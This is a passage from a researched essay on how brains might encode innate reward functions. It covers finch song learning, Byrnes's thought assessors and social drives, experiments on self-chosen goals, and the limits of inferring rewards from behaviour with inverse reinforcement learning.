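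If something like the model is right, genes build a circuit that cancels a certain sound during a certain period of life and connect whatever remains to the dopamine cells, so they don't have to describe the song. They must also help select the sound, because a nestling hears many sounds he should not copy. The selection is partly social. *Neural circuit for social authentication in song learning* describes how young finches learn well from a live tutor and badly from recordings. The review *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* summarises an experiment in which a live tutor's singing caused cells in the periaqueductal grey to release dopamine in a song region, while a recording of the same tutor did not. When the experimenters activated this pathway with light during a recording, the young birds learned from the recording.

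Genes also supply a little of the song. Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016) had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches. The fostered birds learned the Bengalese syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of a zebra finch, and the team found neurons in the zebra finch's auditory cortex that respond to those gaps. So the innate instruction seems to be something like "copy the song of the adult singing near you, but with this rhythm".

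### A listener changes the reward

Male finches sing alone to practise and sing to females to court them. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) measured how dopamine signals differed between the two situations in adult males, some of them thirsty. When alone and silent, thirsty males went for water after 78 per cent of the lights that signalled it. They did so least often while singing to a female, and their dopamine response to the light was also smaller then.

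Dopamine in Area X also responded less to song errors when the male sang to a female. The average score for the difference in response between clean and distorted syllables fell from 7.4 when he sang alone to 3.4 when he sang to her. Instead, dopamine rose when she called during his song. Her calls had less than half that effect when he was silent. Knocks, distorted sounds and recordings of female calls produced no reliable response, so the sound of a call was not enough on its own.

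Marblestone is right, in Asterisk, that the value of singing a note correctly depends on who is listening. He slightly overstates the effect when he writes that courtship suppresses the error signals and so freezes the learned song, since a good part of the signal remained in many birds. Roeser and colleagues don't know how the switch works and suggest that the hypothalamus may help set the priorities.

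Gadagkar told the Zuckerman Institute that it is "a big question" whether similar systems are at work when people learn to speak or play an instrument. Approval is harder to explain than either. The model a finch imitates is a sound, and genes can arrange for a hearing region to store it. But a person's idea of an admired colleague draws on faces, conversations, reputations and knowledge about a profession, and nothing determines in advance where in the cortex it will be stored.

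### Thought assessors

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols connect to the things they stand for. Byrnes thinks the brain faces a version of it whenever an innate reward has to respond to a learned idea. He writes that the problem had stumped him since 2019, and he offers his solution as a hypothesis in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

Byrnes's solution depends on circuits he calls thought assessors. Each one learns to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do, such as raise goosebumps, make the person cry or prepare them to run away. One of them predicts how good or bad a thought is overall. Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of these circuits, mainly in and around the striatum.

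A fear of spiders illustrates the steps:

1. A spider crosses the floor. The superior colliculus has a crude innate detector for that sort of movement, and the steering subsystem raises an alarm.
2. A thought assessor receives input from a great many neurons in the cortex. At first it has no idea which of them matter.
3. After each alarm, and each false prediction of one, the assessor strengthens its connections from neurons that helped to predict the alarm and weakens the others. Some of the useful neurons happen to be those that represent spiders.
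4. Someone says that there is a spider under the bed. The same neurons become active, the assessor predicts an alarm, and the steering subsystem treats the prediction as grounds for a real one.

The steering subsystem never has to represent a spider. All it receives is a prediction of its own response.

In *Social drives 1*, a later essay, Byrnes explains why ordinary learning would not be enough. Suppose that seeing a spider is worth −8, and that the mere belief that one is nearby starts at −8 too, because the two situations are so alike. Suppose also that each experience halves the gap between the learned value and the reward that actually arrives. If the innate circuit punishes only the sight, then believing without seeing brings a reward of 0, and the fear wears off:

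| Times the person has believed but not seen | Learned value if only the sight is punished | Learned value if the belief also triggers punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −8 |
| 1 | −4 | −8 |
| 2 | −2 | −8 |
| 3 | −1 | −8 |

A person with only the simpler system could feel better about a spider by closing his eyes.

The spider example is imperfect because believing that an unseen spider is nearby often leads to seeing it. The prediction-error formula includes the value of what comes next, so the belief would stay somewhat unpleasant even without a thought assessor. Byrnes gives a better example in the same essay: an important person says something confusing, and an hour later the listener realises it was a compliment and immediately feels pleased. Nothing around her has changed, so the reward must have come from the thought.

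It is less clear why the thought assessor doesn't learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Byrnes's answer, worked out for people rather than spiders, is that learning pauses. The brainstem has innate detectors for human faces, voices and touch. While they are active, a predictor learns what else goes with the presence of a person. When they are inactive, it stops learning but keeps responding, so an absent friend still counts as a person. Byrnes says this account is simplified. If the predictor learned only when a person was present, it could be right every time during learning by responding to everything, so the full mechanism also needs some way to learn when not to respond.

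### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes uses this mechanism to explain two social drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering. These reactions reverse for someone seen as an enemy, which produces spite. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend or an idol thinks well of us and unpleasant to believe that they think badly of us, which would explain the scientist's shame after a blunder.

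Because a belief is enough, people can get Approval Reward by imagining an audience. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes gives the example of someone whose friends like baggy jeans. He feels a little proud when he puts on a pair, because he pictures how they would react, and again when he sneers at a stranger in skinny jeans, because they would enjoy that too. Byrnes thinks the imagined version is a faint echo of real admiration but very easy to get. He guesses that many people may turn their attention to it 10,000 times a day, and says they may not notice themselves doing it.

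The account covers a lot of ordinary life, including pride, conformity and kindness to people far away, but readers of the essays found cases that fit it less well. One reader, commenting on *Social drives 1*, cites work by Tesser and others from 1988 on how people react when someone outdoes them at something they care about. The closer they are to that person, the more threatening it feels, whereas Sympathy Reward should make a close friend's success the most enjoyable. The same reader asks why soldiers can feel compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes could answer that several drives operate at once, and envy surely exists alongside sympathy. But without numbers for how strong each drive is, the account could fit almost any mixture of feelings.

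Another objection is that approval doesn't explain how norms begin. If people enforce a rule because their friends will approve, someone must already have approved of enforcing it. A reader of *Social drives 2* points out that sympathy for victims could start a rule against violence but hardly a rule about clothes. Byrnes replies that a pattern of social behaviour first arises for non-social reasons, and people then come to care about the pattern itself. This seems reasonable, though it explains norms partly by history rather than by innate drives.

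### How much of this is evidence

Animal experiments give some support to several parts of the theory. Hunger neurons in the hypothalamus become less active when a mouse sees and smells food, so innate circuits can respond to predictions. Rats that had lost sodium approached a lever they had previously avoided, so an innate need can act through a learned cue. Neither experiment involved anything as abstract as another animal's opinion.

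In Asterisk, Marblestone also cites a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which makes it easier to believe that crude innate signals can teach sophisticated ideas. The model starts with a simple detector for things that make other things move, uses it to learn what hands look like, and then uses hands and faces to learn where people are looking. Marblestone also describes the finch as having something like a thought assessor for "my song matches my tutor's". The comparison helps, but the finch experiments don't depend on it. Gong and colleagues get an error signal from a circuit that cancels a sound, with no component that learns to predict an innate reaction.

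Laughter is one of Byrnes's most developed examples. He proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when there are mild signs of danger and good reasons to feel safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. A thought assessor then learns which other situations have that mixture, and eventually the child laughs at jokes. Marblestone writes that researchers have found these circuits in tickled rats, but Brecht's laboratory did not show that the midbrain cells it studied weigh danger against safety.

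Marblestone writes that Byrnes's ideas about anatomy and particular social instincts "are not fully biologically or algorithmically fleshed out". He thinks that testing them without a unified map of the brain would be a somewhat unguided search, and he expects the necessary mapping to take very large projects and more than a few years. Byrnes presented an earlier set of examples, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, as illustrations of the kind of algorithm to look for, not as accurate descriptions. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward may well be good conjectures, but no experiment has recorded either in a human brain.

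### Could people learn to care?

Beren Millidge, another researcher who connects neuroscience to AI alignment, argued in 2023 that empathy did not have to evolve as a special ability. In his view, the brain learns to predict how good or bad situations are, and because my being hurt is similar to your being hurt, a prediction learned from my own injuries will also apply to yours. Byrnes quotes this view in *Against empathy-by-default* and rejects it. He thinks the two situations are not so similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as when someone likes feta but dislikes tofu. If your injury never hurts me, I should soon learn the difference, just as the man with the simpler system stopped worrying about spiders he couldn't see.

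Approval could be explained even more simply, as a secondary reward. The people who feed and comfort a baby also smile and speak warmly to her, so smiles could become rewarding because they predict food and comfort. Later, praise, good marks and a thumbs-up on Facebook could become rewarding in the same way. On this account, most of the difference between a proud person and an indifferent one comes from upbringing and culture.

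The variety of human customs doesn't settle whether the reward for approval is innate. Byrnes claims only that being admired is innately rewarding, so he can accept that culture decides which jeans are admirable. Finches' songs also vary from tutor to tutor, which could make them look wholly cultural, but the birds' readiness to copy seems to be innate.

The accounts differ over what should happen when a social signal stops predicting anything else. A secondary reward should fade, and so should a feeling that spilled over from one's own injuries. A reward that an innate circuit produces each time the signal appears should last much longer.

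An experiment on sympathy could have rats repeatedly watch a companion receive a mild shock behind a window, with no consequences for themselves. Each rat would also hear a tone that used to precede shocks to itself but no longer did. The researchers would adjust the two so that the rat avoided both equally at the start. If avoidance of the companion's distress faded as fast as avoidance of the tone, that would support Millidge's account. If it lasted much longer, something must be renewing it. The researchers could then silence cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem that might be responsible during these sessions. Byrnes's theory predicts that the avoidance would now fade like the response to the tone, and that it would return once the cells were working again and the rat saw its companion receive more shocks.

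Even innate reactions weaken with repetition, so the comparison with the tone matters more than whether the rat ever gets used to the sight. The greater difficulty is knowing which cells to silence. Approval is harder still to test, because by the time a child understands that someone thinks well of her, people have been smiling at her while feeding her for years. Nobody could ethically raise a child otherwise. Researchers might instead study whether children care less about praise when their caregivers seldom praised them, using adopted children to separate upbringing from inherited temperament. That would be weaker evidence than the rat experiment could give.

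### The four questions for song and for approval

A songbird is rewarded when it sings a syllable that matches its tutor's better than its recent attempts did. In Byrnes's theory, you are rewarded by approval when you believe that someone who matters thinks well of you. The brain may have innate detectors that respond to that person's face and voice, but nobody has found cells that respond to that person's opinion of you.

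Researchers nearly have a formula for the size of the finch's signal, which is the current match minus a weighted average of earlier ones. They still have to choose the acoustic features that define a match, and the formula changes when a female arrives. For approval, there are only rough comparisons. Real praise should count for more than imagined praise, and an idol's opinion for more than a stranger's. Byrnes hopes to write a version of these drives into a machine, and these comparisons are not enough to do that.

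Dopamine carries the finch's song-error signal to Area X, and Roeser and colleagues rarely found that signal in another part of the striatum. But Area X also receives dopamine signals about water and about a female's calls, so this channel is not used only for song errors. Nobody has found a separate channel for approval in people. An approval signal would presumably have to reach many more kinds of learning than the song-error signal does, since people will change their clothes, work or religion to be well thought of.

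How genes build the machinery is the least understood part in both cases. In finches, researchers can start with the neurons that register the gaps in a song, because the preference these neurons carry persists even in birds raised by another species. In Byrnes's theory, human genes would only have to build detectors for faces and voices, a predictor with connections from much of the cortex, and a switch that controls when the predictor learns. The genes would not have to encode the concept of a colleague, but the switch would have to work correctly whatever the brain had learned.

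## Self-chosen goals and whether people have a single reward function

People can give value to something new within seconds, though they may take years to form the idea of an admired colleague. If an experimenter shows people two abstract pictures and tells them that one is the goal, they will work to get it. Their genes cannot have prepared them for that picture, and it has never come with food, comfort or praise. Perhaps it gets its value from something they already find rewarding, such as doing well. Or perhaps the brain can set its own rewards. If so, even a complete account of the innate rewards would leave out much of what trains an adult.

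### Learning from an arbitrary picture

In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) found that people could learn from unfamiliar pictures in place of an ordinary reward such as points. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine circuits.

Learning from such goals is harder than learning from points, and Molinaro and Collins (2025) tried to find out why in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*. Berkeley students had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks of trials, a correct press brought up "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the other blocks, each trial began with two abstract pictures, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a correct press brought up the goal picture. Participants then pressed a separate key to "collect"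 each good outcome, so the researchers could check that they had recognised it.

Two versions of the task, which Molinaro and Collins had first reported in 2023, show the cost of a changing goal:

| Goal pictures | Participants | Correct when learning from points | Correct when learning from goal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair on every trial | 90 | 80% | 67% |
| Same pair throughout | 93 | 80% | 77% |

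Guessing would give 33 per cent, so people learned a good deal even from pictures they had only just seen. Failing to recognise the goal doesn't seem to explain the gap, because when the pictures changed every time, people still made the right collection response on 95 per cent of goal trials, compared with 98 per cent for points. With a fixed pair of pictures, the gap had almost closed by the end of each block, at 93 per cent for points and 92 per cent for pictures.

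Molinaro and Collins think people first hold the goal in working memory, the small store people use to remember a phone number while dialing it. This leaves less room for learning the keys. If the goals stay the same and have something in common, people can reduce them to a rule such as "purple is good". This rule is the compressed reward function in the paper's title, and it can move into long-term memory, which frees up working memory.

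Their new experiments mostly support this. Among 54 participants, accuracy fell steadily as the number of picture pairs in a block rose from one to four, even though only the pair on the screen mattered in each trial. Another 51 participants had goals made from simple shapes. In some blocks, a single feature marked every goal, such as the shape being filled in. In others, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. The goals appeared equally often in both kinds of block, but by the second block of each kind, people got 71 per cent right with the simple rule and 61 per cent with the complicated one.

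Repeating the same pair more often had little effect on accuracy, which was 66, 61 and 64 per cent when the pair appeared in 75, 50 and 25 per cent of a stimulus's trials. But when a picture was the goal on some trials and the nongoal on others, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for a consistent goal. People therefore carry something over from earlier trials rather than just looking up the current label and starting afresh each time, though the experiments don't show how the brain builds or stores the rule.

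It is less clear that the picture became a reward. It also indicated that people had pressed the right key, and people can learn from a correction without finding it rewarding. The signals in dopamine circuits don't rule this out, since dopamine in rats also tracks surprises about cues that have no value. The best evidence that the picture gained value comes from the experiment with a fixed pair, where people rated the pictures on a five-point scale. They liked the goal picture 0.05 points more than the other one at the start and 0.65 points more at the end. But this could be because people who were learning well saw the goal picture more often, and familiarity can make people like a picture.

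### Borrowed value

Even if the picture did become a reward, its value may have come from something the person already wanted. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, distinguishes ends, which a person values for their own sake, from means, which she values for what they bring. He points out that someone who follows an experimenter's instructions may not care about the task at all. She may want to feel capable, avoid boredom, please the experimenter or just do as she was asked. The picture would then be a means to those ends.

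Something first valued as a means can become an end in itself. Rigoli describes a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unattractive by linking it with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, so the cue had become a secondary reward that could keep its value after the primary reward lost its own. Rigoli thinks people can also acquire ends by copying what they see someone else pursue.

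Rigoli uses "reward function" for everything a person treats as an end, including what she has learned to want. Nobody could write that function down once and for all, because it changes whenever she acquires a new end. But the innate part could stay the same. The rats' cue needed sugar to gain its value, and a goal picture may likewise need an innate wish to be competent or to please someone.

The most natural reply to anyone who takes self-chosen goals as evidence against an innate reward function is that a goal still needs some reason to matter, and the reason may be innate. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children seek bonds and joint activity with adults in every culture studied, and that they are often curious even when curiosity brings no other reward. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* also traces people's sociality, norm-following and self-image to innate drives. If pleasing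 an experimenter is innately rewarding, no new reward function is needed to explain why her picture is worth having.

A fixed rule can also produce changing rewards. "Reaching whatever you are trying to reach is worth 1" is a single rule, but it rewards a purple picture today and a law degree in ten years. Similarly, the rule for salt gives a different reward when the body's sodium changes. So the experiments with pictures don't show that the brain rewrites its innate function.

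However, this reply explains goals a little too easily, since one can always add another innate motive, such as a wish to be consistent or to finish things. A better test would copy the rat experiment. After several days with a fixed goal picture, people could sit alone in a room with two keys, one that shows the old goal picture and one that shows an equally familiar picture. The experimenter would tell them that the study was over and that nobody would see what they pressed. If they kept choosing the goal picture, it would have become an end in itself. The researchers could then check whether this happened less in people who had never cared about doing well in the study, as the borrowed-value account predicts.

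### The reward paradox

A board-game program receives its reward of +1 through a channel made for that purpose, but nature has no such channel. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain as sensations, and the brain has to work out how good they are. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this the "reward paradox". Reinforcement learning explains how rewards shape behaviour, but not where an animal's rewards come from.

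Juechems and Summerfield accept that evolution supplied the rewards for basic needs such as food, but doubt that it could have supplied rewards for everything people pursue. They instead extend drive reduction from bodily needs to goals that people acquire during their lives. Someone might have set points for savings, professional status or moral worth, and anything that brought her closer to one would be rewarding, as food is to a hungry animal. If a student who wants to become a lawyer has five exams left, passing one reduces the distance from 5 to 4 and gives a reward of 1. Passing the same exam gives no reward to someone who has no interest in law. The student's decision is also easier, because she picks a goal and looks for steps that bring it closer instead of comparing the total reward of every possible career.

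One of their supporting experiments asked people to stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. The zoo's earnings equalled the number of its scarcer animal, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2. Adding 3 lions would raise this to 5, while adding 3 elephants would change nothing. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how much each choice evened up the numbers, regardless of the total number of animals. This fits the idea that the brain measures progress towards a balance. But the experimenters had set the balance as the goal and paid people for it, and Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that both animals were eventually worth money.

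In one study, taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even when customers were plentiful and fares were high. This looks like a set point for money, though it may also be a simple way to decide when to stop work.

The theory's main difficulty is explaining the goals themselves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people choose a goal because reaching it will be rewarding. If reward is just progress towards a goal, this explanation becomes circular. Juechems and Summerfield recognise the problem. They suggest that simple needs may give rise to more complex goals, and that other goals come from friends and advertisers. They admit that they do not know how people compute goals, and think the process is probably partly arbitrary.

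So if they are right, researchers know much less than the work on food and water suggests. They know something about the innate set points for water and salt, but for most of what adults want, they would have to discover how a person acquires a set point, and they have hardly begun. The origin of even the innate set points needs explaining, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* notes that theories of this kind eventually leave that to evolution.

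### Goals that a learner generates

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a model in which a learner picks a goal and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches that goal and 0 otherwise. A higher-level rule, the "subjective function", determines which goal it picks. Gershman, who also defends the prediction-error theory of dopamine, suggests, for example, a rule that picks the goal with the largest expected prediction error, roughly the goal at which the learner's performance will most exceed its current estimate.

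If V is the value the learner would actually obtain by pursuing a goal, and V̂ is its present estimate, then the discounted prediction errors along the way add up to V − V̂. The intermediate estimates cancel out. With some invented values:

| Goal | V | V̂ | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Achievable, but the learner underestimates itself | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
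| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner picks the achievable goal and loses interest once it has mastered it. Similarly, few people want to solve the same puzzle twice. Gershman also cites an experiment in which adults asked children aged four and five to fetch a pencil from a wall. Most took one within easy reach, but when the adults suggested making a game of it, the children tended to choose a harder goal, a pencil higher up, and pursue it sensibly by jumping.

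Gershman allows for a mixture of value and surprise, in which each goal scores V − (1 − α)V̂ and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the achievable goal in the table scores 0.50 and the mastered one 0.475. If α is 0.8, they score 0.56 and 0.76, so the learner returns to the mastered goal. To predict a person's goals, one would have to measure that person's α, and Gershman suggests that it may vary between people.

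The proposal has some gaps, and Gershman says it isn't yet a fully worked-out algorithm. A learner that could foresee its own pleasant surprises should raise its estimates, which would leave no surprise to expect. Gershman avoids this by assuming that the estimates stay fixed, or change slowly, while the learner chooses. In the simple version, every goal is also worth 1 on completion, so a starving person has no more reason to choose getting a sandwich than getting a pencil. The proposal would also need something like a drive for food.

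A learner that chooses its own goals still has a fixed objective. Gershman acknowledges that his model can be rewritten as ordinary reinforcement learning if the learner's own condition counts as part of the situation. The rule for picking goals would then be the innate part, and it might be fairly short. If he is right, listing the things people find rewarding is partly the wrong way to find the innate reward function, because the list would include pencils, puzzles and world records, which aren't innate rewards. The reward function would be knowable, but nobody has yet shown that people use this rule.

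### Active inference

Active inference, a more radical theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, does without reward. It holds that the brain predicts what it will sense and acts to make the predictions come true. In this theory, a thirsty animal drinks because its brain gives a high probability to being well hydrated. Juechems and Summerfield connect this with their view that animals must infer what is rewarding, and may even be unsure whether they are hungry or tired.

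Active inference is closer to reinforcement learning than it sounds. Suppose the brain assigns a probability of 0.90 to being well hydrated, 0.09 to being thirsty and 0.01 to being severely dehydrated. The natural logarithms are about −0.1, −2.4 and −4.6. An animal that tries to stay in probable states will avoid dehydration much as if those logarithms were its rewards. The theories still differ over how animals explore and deal with uncertainty, since active inference also gives them a reason to seek information.

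Describing goals as expectations instead of rewards leaves open mostly the same questions that researchers already ask about innate rewards. An animal cannot have learned all these expectations from experience, because one that had always been thirsty would then expect thirst and do nothing about it. Some must be innate, and researchers would still have to find out what they are, how strong they are and how genes build them.

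### One function, several or none

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), asks whether an AI meant to learn what people value should learn their reward functions. He defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat things as having value for the purposes of learning. Food and some social contact would be part of it, but ice cream, books and particular friends would not, because people have to learn to value them. He sees some appeal in the idea, because a life that scored highly would include food, good relationships and little pain, as well as knowledge if progress in learning is rewarding.

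But Butlin doubts that each person has one such function. Psychologists widely accept that people have several systems for learning values, and these might use different reward functions. The salt experiments show how systems can disagree, since a new need immediately changed the value of a cue but often not the value of an action. This is only weak support for Butlin, because two systems with the same reward function can reach different values if one learns more slowly.

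Songbirds are a better example, because the same burst of noise can punish a finch's singing and reward him for visiting a place. If human brains work like this, an event has no single value to a person. Researchers would have to specify which learning system they meant, and they could know one system's reward function while knowing nothing about the others.

Even a single system might not be able to put all its goals on one scale. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* argues that some biological goals involve limits, such as gathering food while keeping danger below a certain level. Suppose foraging brings an animal 10 units of food with a 2 per cent risk of death, staying at home brings nothing and carries no risk, and the animal can tolerate an average risk of 1 per cent a day. Its best policy is to forage on half the days, chosen at random. No fixed rewards for the outcomes would make this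 policy better than all others. If foraging is worth more than staying at home, the animal should always forage, and if it is worth less, the animal should never forage. If they are worth the same, any mixture is equally good.

This is a sound objection to a simple reward function, but it doesn't rule out a more complicated one. An animal that remembered yesterday's risk could get a lower reward for going out two days running, and would then forage on alternate days. The average would be the same, though a predator could more easily predict when the animal would go out. The reward function would need memory as an input, which makes it harder to discover but not impossible.

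Butlin's other worry is about where the learner ends and its environment begins. Reinforcement learning treats reward as coming from outside the learner, but a person's reward signals arise inside her own brain. Andrew Barto, one of the inventors of temporal difference learning, therefore treats the learner as something like a small agent inside the mind, with the rest of the brain and body as its environment. Butlin points out the odd consequence that, if the signal is what counts, someone could have a very rewarding life by lying still while a machine stimulated her brain.

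In slides from a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx suggests solving this problem by treating reward signals as information about what is valuable to the person. Electrical stimulation would then give false information, like a fuel gauge stuck on full. This fits better with how most people feel about such a machine. It also means that a perfect recording of the signal would leave the reward function partly unknown, because researchers would still have to discover what the signal was supposed to indicate. To describe a brain, researchers can put the boundary in either place as long as they cover both what triggers the signal and what the signal trains.

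Butlin also allows that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of how people learn and choose, in which case they would have no reward function. Recent work gives this some support. Molinaro and Collins use a reinforcement learning model to describe their results, but they don't claim that it matches a mechanism in the brain, and they expect it to reflect working memory as well. In 2026, Collins published a model of habit and working memory as an alternative account of human reward-based learning. If people mostly remember which key was right and repeat what they have often done, laboratory tasks of this kind may reveal very little about reward.

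How much this matters depends on how broadly one defines reinforcement learning. In the narrow sense, it means gradually adjusting estimates of value in response to a single number, and people may do less of this than researchers used to think. In the broad sense, it means only that some signals the learner did not choose help determine what it comes to want. Byrnes's theory needs only the broad sense. His steering subsystem sends out many kinds of training signal, and the theory does not limit how much the cortex can plan, remember and imagine. If an experiment showed that working memory explained results previously credited to prediction errors, most of his theory would still stand. A human goal that owed nothing to any innate signal would be much harder for him to explain, but the experiments with pictures have not found one, since every participant had some reason to do what the experimenter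 asked.

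## Recovering the reward function from behaviour and from brain wiring

Most of what researchers know about innate rewards comes from experiments on one need at a time, such as thirst or the need for company. Two other methods could in principle cover many rewards at once. One is to work out which rewards would make an animal's observed behaviour sensible. The other is to map the brain's cells and connections and look for the circuits that compute reward. Both have advanced a good deal in the 2020s, mostly in mice and flies, but neither has yet produced an innate reward function for any mammal.

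### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the inverse problem its standard form in 2000. According to the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science, Neuroscience, and AI*, they assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and treated the task as linear programming, which here means finding numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities.

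Suppose a mouse comes to a junction with water on the left and nothing on the right, and always turns left. If it is choosing as well as it can, left must be worth at least as much as right. A bigger maze provides more inequalities, one for every option the mouse passed up, but many reward functions still satisfy them all. At the junction, left could be worth 1 and right 0, or left 100 and right 99. Both could even be worth 0, since the mouse would then lose nothing by turning left. Ng and Russell chose the reward function that made the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the largest margin, but a mouse's real rewards need not have a large margin.

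Many later methods assume that animals make mistakes, and make fewer of them when the options differ more in value. In the usual version, the odds of choosing left over right are e raised to the difference in value. If a mouse turns left 88 per cent of the time, the odds are about 7.3 to 1, and the difference is the natural logarithm of 7.3, or about 2. We can therefore use the mistakes to estimate how much more the mouse values left, but only relative to how erratically it chooses. If the difference in value were twice as large and the mouse chose twice as erratically, it would turn left just as often.

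### Rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that some rewards make no difference to what a learner should do. Suppose an animal gets a reward of 5 whenever it enters a side room and loses 5 whenever it leaves. The rewards from a visit add up to zero, however long the animal stays. Unless the session can end while it is inside, it has no more reason to visit the room than an animal that doesn't care about the room, and an observer who saw only their choices could not tell the two apart.

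The general rule allows for discounting. Give every situation a number, Φ, and add this to the reward for moving from one situation to the next:

extra reward = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

By the theorem, whatever behaviour was best before is still best. If Φ is 5 inside the room and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9, then the added reward is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for entering, 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 for each further step inside, and −5 for leaving. An animal that enters, waits for one step and leaves gets a discounted total of 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0.

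This creates a problem for the study of hunger. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, reward is the reduction in an animal's drive, so a meal that takes the drive from 100 to 36 gives an immediate reward of 64. A second animal might get no reward for eating but receive a penalty at every step equal to a tenth of its current drive. Its penalty is 10 per step before the meal and 3.6 afterwards, so the meal saves it 6.4 per step from then on. With γ at 0.9, the discounted sum of those savings is also 64. The two animals would make the same choices about any series of meals, although one finds food rewarding and the other finds hunger unpleasant. Researchers who study hunger neurons disagree about a very similar question.

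Even dopamine recordings might not distinguish the two. When the second animal is hungry and expects no food, it has learned to expect a loss of 10 at every step, so the value of its state is −100. If it then eats unexpectedly, the value rises to −36 and its prediction error is −3.6 + 0.9 × (−36) + 100 = 64, the same as the first animal's. The signals would differ only before the animals had learned what hunger and food lead to. An animal's first experience of a need is therefore especially informative, as it was for the rats that had never been short of sodium.

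Changing the surroundings removes simpler ambiguities. If the mouse always turns left, an experimenter can move the water to the right and see whether the mouse follows it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a result by Amin and Singh that an observer who watched optimal behaviour in every possible environment could recover the reward function, except for its scale and zero point, which don't affect choices. The result applies when reward depends only on the animal's situation and its action. Rewards for moving between two situations, like those for the side room, can cancel out in every environment, so behaviour wouldn't reveal them.

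### When the animal may be choosing badly

All this assumes that the animal chooses well, or at least that its mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person or animal as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both. At the junction, each of these combinations makes the mouse turn left towards the water:

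| What the mouse finds rewarding | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Water | Picks the best option |
| Avoiding water | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | Turns left, whatever the rewards are |
| Turning left, for its own sake | Takes the largest immediate reward |

The second row is the most troubling. A perfectly perverse planner with the reward function −R behaves exactly like a perfect planner with the reward function R. We can't distinguish them by moving the water, because both mice will follow it. Given a longer list of responses, one for each situation, the mice in the last two rows can also reproduce anything a real mouse does.

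Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't give us a reason to choose the first row. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. The perverse pair needs hardly any extra code, since it only reverses two signs. The last two rows need little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of a person also has to specify what she wants and how she falls short of it. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because program length depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

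This ambiguity could lead a machine meant to act on someone's behalf to choose badly for her. Suppose it is told that one of two options is worth +1 to her and the other −1, but not which is which. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, which is 1 less than the better option and half the largest possible shortfall of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that a machine with no information about the reward function can never guarantee a shortfall of less than half the maximum.

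The perverse planner is less of a problem for the innate reward function, though, because a reward in this sense is whatever makes an animal repeat what led to it. If an animal always sought out "punishments", someone must have labelled them wrongly. Defining reward this way adds an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann think inference requires, but a harmless one.

Ordinary irrationality is harder to handle. Someone might play slot machines every evening and say she wishes she didn't. Perhaps the excitement is worth the money to her, or she misjudges the odds, or she is acting out of habit. Each explanation implies a different reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions needed to choose between them "normative", because observation alone cannot supply them. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some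 of these assumptions. Other researchers have assumed a specific bias, such as giving too little weight to the future, and inferred its strength together with the person's preferences, which works only if they have picked the right bias.

Evidence from the brain could narrow the possible explanations of the gambler's behaviour. Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal in mice that strengthens whatever action the animal usually takes, regardless of reward. If a similar signal explained the gambler's behaviour, that would favour habit as the explanation. Researchers would still have to assume that this circuit is part of her planner rather than her reward function, but the brain evidence would support that assumption much better than her behaviour alone could.

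### Thirsty mice in a maze

Biologists have begun to use inverse reinforcement learning despite these problems. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2018) applied it to roundworms moving through areas of different temperature and found that fed and unfed worms used different strategies. In 2022 the method was still rare in neuroscience, according to *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, which used a version that lets an animal's rewards change over time.

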